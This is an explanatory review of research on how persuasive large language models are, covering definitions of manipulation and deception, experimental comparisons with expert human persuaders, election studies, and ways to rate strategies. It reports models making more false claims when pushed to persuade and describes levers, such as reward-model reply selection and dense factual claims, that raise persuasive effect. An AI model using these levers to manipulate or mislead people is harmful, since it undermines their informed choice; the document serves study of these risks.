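# Persuasion by large language models: the quality of their strategies and how it is evaluated

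## What persuasion by a language model is, and what can be measured about it

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. People use these models to draft campaign messages, fundraising appeals and advertisements, and researchers have had them try to change people's minds in conversations about vaccines, elections and conspiracy theories. In such an exchange, the persuader tries to influence the target, and either can be a person or a model.

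Persuasion is an intentional effort to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Definitions differ on whether the effort has to succeed. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) starts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition, which counts only successful efforts that leave the target free to choose. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) does not require success. Its definition suits testing better, because researchers also need to count how often a model tries to persuade and fails.

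It is awkward to call a language model's persuasion "intentional", because scholars disagree about whether models can have beliefs and intentions or only learn the form of language. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe this dispute and avoid it by asking what produces the behaviour. A model may write persuasively because its training text contained a lot of persuasion, because its developers rewarded it for persuading, or because the user instructs it to. In most experiments the researcher writes the goal into the instructions, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether the model has intentions of its own.

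### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Much work on AI uses a classification of influence that *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adopted from ethics. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion and exploitation, and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open influence through reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the target's reasoning. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion changes the target's options by threatening a penalty, and the target may give in without changing their mind about anything else.

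A daughter wants her father, who avoids doctors, to book a medical check-up. She could show him what a blood pressure test can detect and what treatment can achieve, which is rational persuasion. She could wait until a friend's funeral has shaken him and press him that evening, which is manipulation. She could deceive him by saying that the clinic called about a worrying result, or coerce him by threatening to stop paying his rent.

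Some authors use the word "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI agents that influence one another, distinguishes persuasion, which acts on the target's reasoning, from deception, which acts on its factual premises, and coercion, which acts on its incentives. In this account, deception requires its own skills, such as spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites philosophers who treat deception as a kind of manipulation and others who treat manipulation as a kind of deception. Anyone comparing two papers on "persuasion" therefore has to check whether both count lying as persuasion.

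The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. Suppose the daughter gives her father a list of true facts, all in favour of the check-up, and leaves out that screening sometimes raises false alarms. He can verify every item and still not know about that risk. Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line exists in cases like this. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), scholars broadly agree that deception depends on the intention to cause a belief the sender thinks is false, even if everything the sender says is true. By that criterion, the list is deceptive if she wants him to conclude that check-ups have no drawbacks and knows that they do. If he understands that she is arguing one side, it looks more like ordinary advocacy. One-sided information is also common in the experiments themselves. When Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model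 for manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, even the comparison group, which never talked to the model, read cards that favoured one side.

Appeals to fear raise a different problem for defining manipulation. Few people would call a graphic warning about smoking manipulative just because it tells the smoker nothing new, yet it would be if manipulation were any influence by non-rational means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the philosopher Robert Noggle's alternative, in which persuaders manipulate when they try to produce an emotion that does not fit the situation. By that test, a daughter who tries to make her father dread sudden death is manipulating him if he is healthy, but not if he has chest pains.

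On one version of this view, the fear has to fit the danger as the speaker sees it, and on another it has to fit the actual danger. If the daughter sincerely but badly overestimates the risk, she is manipulating him only on the second version. The first version is hard to apply to a language model, since it depends on what the model itself takes to be true. Akbulut and colleagues instead count visible features of the text, which they call manipulative cues.

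Defining manipulation as hidden influence, as Jones and Bergen do, leaves out most nagging and guilt trips, because the target usually notices them. The encyclopedia's entry describes serious objections to each of the definitions based on bypassed reason, trickery and pressure, and some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition is possible. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but shames the client about his body. They separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Good reasons can lead someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to, and a manipulated person may end up better off.

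### Strategy, message and result

The daughter now asks a language model for help. She tells it that her father is 62, thinks doctors go looking for problems, and is proud of still driving everywhere himself. The model suggests that she avoid mentioning illness, present the check-up as a way to keep driving for another twenty years, and let him pick the date. This plan is a persuasion strategy, a choice of which appeals to make to a target and in what order. The message is the wording that carries out the strategy. The result is what the father then believes, feels and does.

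The strategy, the message and the outcome can each be good while another is bad, so one father's booking is weak evidence of how good the strategy was. The driving strategy may suit him, but the model may turn it into a long letter in the style of a health leaflet, which he stops reading at the second line. Or the model may write a warm, funny text that tells him to trust the experts, when his complaint is that he does not trust them. The strategy and message may both be good, but the clinic may have no appointments until spring. He may also get a clumsy text based on a poor plan and book the next morning because his neighbour has just gone into hospital.

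*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), a survey of studies on people, distinguishes changes in a person's belief (he now thinks check-ups find treatable problems), attitude (he is less averse to having one), intention (he says he will go) and action (he goes). Many studies measure intentions but not actions, because actions are harder to observe, though intentions can be a poor guide to what people do.

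Bozdag and colleagues describe researchers' lists of eight, ten and forty persuasion strategies. The longest separates ethical from unethical techniques. Its sample messages against smoking include a logical appeal to health statistics, an appeal to the grief a smoker's illness would cause the family, and an invented claim that one puff causes irreversible brain damage. No list has become standard, partly because some entries, such as giving information about a donation, fit only one task.

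People can also judge some qualities of a strategy before anyone uses it, such as whether the driving idea is more original than the usual advice, whether the daughter could carry it out, and whether it suits this man. They need results to learn whether it is effective.

### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from randomised experiments on people. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 adults who put off seeing a doctor and ask them to rate the statement "I should have a check-up this year" from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to chat with a model that either argues for check-ups or, for the control group, talks about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Say the average rises from 40 to 52 in the check-up group and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The model didn't argue for check-ups with the control group, so that group's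 3-point rise must have another cause, perhaps thinking about the question twice. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two changes, 12 − 3 = 9 points.

Papers usually call an average shift of 9 points on a 0–100 scale a shift of 9 percentage points, which is easy to misread. Everyone may have moved by about 9 points, or a fifth of the participants may have moved by 45 points and the rest not at all. In studies that report the share of people who agree with a statement, a shift of 9 percentage points means that nine more people in every hundred agree.

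The measured effect of a message depends on what the control group gets. Some researchers show it nothing, to measure the whole effect of the message, while others give it a text by a human writer, to measure whether the model does better than a person. Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided cards, so they measured what a conversation with the model adds to reading partial information. The effect would probably look larger compared with no information. After the rating scale, they also gave participants tasks in which they could commit to an action, first in principle and then with money. Results also depend on when opinions are measured. Nearly all the experiments that Noels and colleagues reviewed measured them straight after the exchange, and few went back to the participants weeks later.

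Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and many of the most worrying topics are unethical to test on them. Researchers may not, for example, try to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group. Many researchers therefore use simulated targets. A language model plays the person, starts from a set opinion, and answers the persuader over several turns. Researchers may score the persuader by the opinion the target states at the end, or by a fixed rule, such as whether the target agreed to make a payment. They can run thousands of these conversations under identical conditions. The method assumes that the model resists and gives way as the person it plays would. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers dispute this assumption.

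Ratings don't require a target. People score how convincing a message is or pick the stronger of two, and a model judge (a language model that scores the output of another model) can do the same at far lower cost. Raters can also assess a strategy before anyone has written a message that uses it. The weakness of ratings is that they record opinions about persuasion, and readers can call a message very persuasive without changing their own view, as Noels and colleagues point out. The funny text about trusting experts, for example, would probably score well with everyone except the father. Bozdag and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether model judges agree with human raters.

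### Ability, willingness and propensity

A low score can mean that a model persuades badly or did not try. Ability is how well a model persuades when it tries. Willingness is whether it tries when asked. Propensity is how often it uses a kind of influence without being asked.

Dementaviciute and colleagues argue that scores from automated tests combine ability with willingness, because the tests instruct the model to persuade and some models decline. If the daughter asks for a message containing an invented test result and the model refuses, the father is not persuaded, and a scorer who records this as zero cannot distinguish the refusal from a feeble message. Some refusals are harder to spot, because a model told to defend a false claim may instead write a fluent paragraph correcting it.

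Kowal and colleagues test whether a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. They count any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They consider the attempt a risk in itself because an argument that fails on one listener may succeed on another, and a model can send it to many people for very little money. They call their measure propensity, but it is closer to willingness because their instructions tell the model to persuade.

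Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" to mean how often a model's messages contain manipulative cues, and they measured it under two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model to use such cues. In the second, they gave it a hidden goal and warned it not to deceive or invent misinformation, but gave no instructions about cues. The second is closer to unprompted manipulation, although they still told the model which side to argue.

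### How the subject grew

Computer scientists studied persuasion before language models could persuade well. They trained programs to recognise strategies in human writing or to rank arguments, often with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any commenter who changes it. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers turned to what the models could write. Many of the studies from 2023 and 2024 used single messages: participants read one political argument or advertisement and gave their opinion, a design that is easy to run and control. Later studies used live debates and chats, in which the model could answer a person's objections, and by 2025 such experiments had spread to elections in several countries. Automated tests also multiplied, and in 2026 Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published methods on the same fifteen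 models.

Several surveys cover this work. Jones and Bergen focus on definitions and risks, and their review has since appeared in a journal as *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026). Bozdag and colleagues draw on more than 150 papers and discuss models as persuaders, targets and judges. Noels and colleagues cover studies on people from January 2022 to October 2025, and Dementaviciute and colleagues review the automated methods. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares models with human persuaders by pooling results from separate studies into one estimate. Only seven studies were usable, and together they provided twelve estimates from 17,422 participants. This is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and most of the participants came from English-speaking countries.

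## How much models change people's minds and actions

Language models clearly beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers when they competed to change strangers' opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without knowing which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

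The human persuaders were chosen for their skill. In a three-week tournament, 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and roughly the top tenth qualified for the main experiment. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the policy statements they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

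The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
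| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Language models | 6 | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | about 13 |

A group average could hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average. The models were especially good at persuading participants who began by opposing the statement. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% across the human groups.

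The coaching tool let debaters chat with the model that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the participant, and what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

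Slowing the model down made much more difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with the slowed models had just as many turns, so shorter conversations cannot explain the loss. But some of the debaters' disadvantage came from the chat program, which blocked pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers.

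### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The models in that contest had instructions to argue with facts because an earlier study had found that this worked best. In that study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which changes to a model or its instructions make it more persuasive. They compared 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in Britain.

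In an initial test of whether conversation makes a model more persuasive, a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave openly available models the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build these models added about 1.8 points of opinion change. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies train in different and mostly secret ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. They differed in their post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

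Hackenburg and colleagues then tried post-training of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. A second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' original 7.3, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter. The method raised the effect of a small model in Meta's openly available Llama family from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader without going through a large company or its safeguards.

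Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the target's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the target's experiences and listens. Personal data about the participant added less than half a point.

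The factual approach made the models less accurate. Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made far more false claims than its less persuasive predecessor, and the reward model slightly lowered the accuracy of the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims made under that combination were inaccurate.

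Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when told to fabricate information than when given the ordinary instruction to provide facts. This is a weak test, since the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole project, the number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that produces many claims in a few seconds probably makes more mistakes, and participants rarely notice them. In the contest with experts, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

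### Smaller shifts in national elections

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. The model was more persuasive when it discussed policy rather than the candidate's personality, and when it gave specific evidence.

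The effect was larger among voters who supported the other candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. This is the size of the shift, not the share of voters who changed sides. The paper puts the effect at roughly four times the average for traditional political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

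Lin and colleagues found similar effects before national elections in Canada and Poland. In Massachusetts, shifts on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs exceeded 10 points. A likely reason is that few voters had firm views on psychedelics, while nearly all had firm views on Trump.

The researchers looked for 27 persuasion strategies in the models' messages, and supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. They had told the models to stay factual, and most claims were accurate, but claims supporting right-leaning candidates were wrong considerably more often than those supporting left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, but people who encounter such a model elsewhere may not.

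### Information and its rivals

The leading explanation for the models' advantage is that they quickly deliver a lot of relevant information. In the contest with experts, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the models had no significant advantage over people. Participants also rated the slowed models much lower on argument strength and on how much they taught, while ratings for understanding and enjoyment fell only about half as much.

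Slowing a model changes the length of its messages, their speed and the number of claims at once, so their effects can't be separated. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but both are only correlations. Researchers also don't know why more claims help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the target, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Finding the right argument first would work better than giving a long list only if the second explanation is correct.

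A competing explanation is that the models persuade people through their confident style. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, raising it to 78% and lowering it to 62%.

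Claude used words of total certainty, such as "completely", more often than people did, and this statistically explained part of its advantage. But DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often than Claude, and overall it was not significantly more persuasive than people. In the later contest with experts, the models used fewer of these words than the human persuaders and still won. Confident wording may help in a quiz, where the target has little time and wants a single answer, but it can't explain the models' advantage in general.

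Warmth and storytelling are no better as explanations. In the contest with experts, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the rest. Models may still have useful skills that counting claims does not measure. In another comparison with human persuaders, GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as people did, but it also gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands to try. The researcher who described the results in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) considered this help one of the main reasons for its success.

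Another possibility is that people argue back less against a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies considered an AI's position fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

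People may be readier to argue with a human than with a machine, but this cannot explain most of the other results. In the project with 19 models, every participant talked to a machine, and the models that made more claims still persuaded better. The number of claims also helped to predict which human persuaders did well. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 participants in which a model weakened conspiracy beliefs whether people took it for a human or an AI. However, the slowed models in the contest with experts seemed more human to participants, so a greater readiness to argue may have caused part of their loss. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, in which case this explanation overlaps with the one based on the number of claims.

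People's beliefs about an AI can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model persuaded people less when the researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. A model's facts are apparently more persuasive when people trust it to be neutral.

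### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies, including the quiz experiment with Claude, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. They measured the gap as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Their estimate was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. This average hides real differences between the studies, to which they attributed about three quarters of the variation in results.

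The analysis differs from newer results partly because of its date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of those studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The format probably matters more. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single written messages. A person writing a single message can take as long as they like, and the model has no chance to answer an objection with many new facts. If models win by delivering more information in the same conversation, they should lose most of their advantage in this format, as they did when the experimenters slowed them down. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed format, topic and model together, they did find that models fared better against people in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis also ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, which makes it hard to trust.

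The results also depend on which form of human persuasion the model is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) contributed nearly half the participants in the pooled analysis. In its second experiment, one group watched a 30–60 second campaign advertisement and another chatted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model was no more persuasive than the advertisement. This is compatible with the model being much more persuasive than a stranger typing replies, since a finished campaign video is a very different comparison. A campaign that already has good videos might therefore gain less from a chatbot than the comparison with debaters suggests.

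### What people do afterwards

Opinion scales don't measure whether people act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. In the second, which used different persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

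The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most petition signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for signing, which raised it by 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act. Every strategy increased signing, and the differences between them were small. With so little variation and only eight strategies, the comparison could have missed a modest link between attitudes and action.

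Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This makes sense if supporters need prompting more than arguments. An experiment that measures only opinions would find almost no effect on them, though they may be the people a campaign most wants to reach.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with professional fundraisers at soliciting donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than a control group. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect. The model persuaded more people to give, and those who gave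 donated larger amounts.

The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on everything from emotional appeal to help with planning a donation, so we can't tell from the ratings which approach made the difference. The experiment was also limited because the canvassers could only type, and because it is easier to give away a spare pound from a survey than to make a monthly payment from one's own account.

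### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the project with 19 models, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the American election experiment about a third did. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back in September 2026 to participants from the contest with experts. About seven in ten of those who had discussed policy rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

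The models' effect therefore stayed slightly larger than the human one and did not fade faster. Because some effect lasted, it is also less likely that participants had merely given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But when the researchers gave participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser did not donate detectably more than the control group.

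Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain a persuasive effect or weaken it. The quiz experiment gives a reason to expect some weakening, at least when the persuader is often wrong. At first, people chose the answer Claude argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they did with human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. Liu and colleagues found the decline mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers followed its advice less often afterwards, while those who had done the same with a human persuader showed no such change.

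## Originality and feasibility: judging a strategy before it is used

These experiments measured the effects of messages after people received them. A persuader has to choose a strategy before sending a message, when the strategy's originality and feasibility are among the few things anyone can judge.

### New compared with what?

Originality is how far a strategy differs from those that people or models usually propose for the same task. An originality score means little unless the scorer says what the strategy was compared with. Suppose a model advises a daughter to present a check-up to her reluctant father as a way for him to keep driving. If the model gives that advice in forty of fifty answers to the same question, the idea is common for that model. It could still be unusual among people if, say, only two in a hundred others with reluctant fathers thought of it. It might also be familiar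 to specialists, such as a nurse who runs men's health campaigns and knows that clinics have used it for years.

An evaluator can judge a strategy's originality by comparing it with the model's other answers, with human answers, or with known practice. The first comparison helps her decide whether to ask the model again. The second shows whether the model adds anything that people would have missed. The third shows whether anyone has already tried the idea. If the strategy scores low on originality in this last comparison, there may be a record of how well it worked.

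Many studies let raters choose what to compare an idea with when they judge its novelty. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked people how "novel or unexpected" a product idea was. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes a survey that asked how novel an idea seemed compared with other products the rater had seen. A rater who has seen few products will find more ideas novel.

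### What a strategy needs

Feasibility is whether the persuader could carry out the strategy with the access, time, money and information available. The daughter needs a way to reach her father at the right moment, enough time and money, and the facts that the strategy relies on, such as whether the clinic tests eyesight. She also needs the skill to raise the subject without sounding rehearsed. The plan must be legal, which rules out reading his medical records without his consent. Her father has to cooperate with its steps, for instance by coming to lunch, but feasibility does not include his agreeing to the check-up, because effectiveness already covers that.

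Whether a strategy is feasible also depends on who the persuader is. A model with an email account can easily write a different letter to each of ten thousand people, which the daughter could not realistically do, but it can't take someone to lunch, as she easily can.

In this invented example, a panel scores three strategies from 0 to 10. Dividing each score by ten and multiplying the three results gives the product.

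| Strategy | Originality | Feasibility | Fit | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him to go as a favour, because she worries | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.12 |
| Present the check-up as a way to keep driving | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.7 | 0.26 |
| Get his favourite rally driver to invite him to a joint check-up | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 0.10 |

Averaging the scores ranks the rally driver strategy first, although the daughter has no way to contact him, because high scores for originality and fit offset its lack of feasibility. Multiplying the scores ranks the same strategy last, and requiring a feasibility score of at least 5 eliminates it.

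These rules also have faults. A threshold treats a 5 and a 10 alike. Multiplying the scores assumes that a strategy with an 8 is twice as feasible as one with a 4. It also lowers the result as much for an ordinary idea as for an impossible one, so the request for a favour gets only 0.12 because it is so common. If the panel multiplies feasibility by fit and leaves originality out, the three strategies get 0.60, 0.64 and 0.10, and the favour scores nearly as high as the driving idea. It makes sense to multiply only the qualities a strategy needs in order to succeed, which clearly include feasibility but may not include originality.

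### What expert raters miss

The most careful tests of such ratings come from studies of research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language technology to write one research proposal each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the wording would not reveal the source. Then 79 specialists scored them from 1 to 10. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. For feasibility, the model's ideas averaged 6.34 and the human ideas 6.61, a difference that could be chance. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since most writers came up with theirs on the spot.

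The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether both placed the same ideas in the top and bottom quarters. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a large machine-learning conference agreed 72% of the time.

The reviewers' overall scores also barely correlated with feasibility (0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1), compared with 0.73 for novelty. An overall score can therefore hide an impractical idea even more than an average does. The correlation with feasibility may be weak partly because everyone had instructions to propose something manageable, which left less variation in feasibility for reviewers to notice.

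In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. The model had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. Each project took about 100 hours, and new reviewers scored the results. Novelty and effectiveness scores barely changed for the human ideas, but the model's ideas fell from 5.8 to 4.7 on novelty and from 6.0 to 4.1 on effectiveness. The model's ideas ended up slightly below the human ones, which could be chance with so few projects, but there is much stronger evidence that their scores fell further.

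Some of the trouble was that the first reviewers had overlooked problems of feasibility. Six of the model's proposals called for people, often experts or native speakers, to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had named the use of native speakers as a major strength of a proposal. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left these six projects out. Most of it seems to have arisen because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did, and also notice missing comparisons and high computing costs.

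Models also do not always get higher novelty ratings than people. In the survey from *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, respondents rated the novelty of human product ideas at 40.6% on average and GPT-4's at 36.7%. Liu and colleagues tested seven mostly newer models on product design and found the models' ideas more original on average than those of 140 online participants. The studies used different models, different human competitors and different ways of selecting ideas. Si and colleagues, for example, entered only the top-ranked ideas from a very large pool. A finding that models are "more original than people" is therefore specific to the people they were compared with and how the models' answers were selected.

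### Measuring sameness

Researchers can measure semantic distance instead of using raters. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

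*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether models repeat themselves. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. By comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

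Much of that similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The driving strategy and the request for a favour would also score as more similar than their ideas are, because both texts would be about a father, a doctor and an appointment. Some of the repetition was still real, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

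The measure also fails in the other direction, because an unusual style can score as an unusual idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors again with new instructions, such as to write as a poet known for startling images. The answers were much further apart by several measures of distance, but the number of different ideas, as labelled by a model, did not rise significantly.

Counting ideas directly is safer, as long as the count accounts for how common each one is. A standard formula for the effective number of ideas is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that use an idea. Suppose forty of the daughter's fifty answers propose driving, five propose the favour and five list medical facts. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.9, so the three ideas are about as varied as two used equally often. Real metaphors about time gave a similar result.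 Among answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number was 1.86.

A count of distinct ideas still depends on how similar two ideas must be for the scorer to treat them as one. Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic and told it to avoid repeating earlier ones. They discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, which left only about 200. This rule probably exaggerates the repetition, because each new idea is compared with more earlier ones and so is more likely to match one by chance. Even so, asking the model for more ideas clearly brought diminishing returns.

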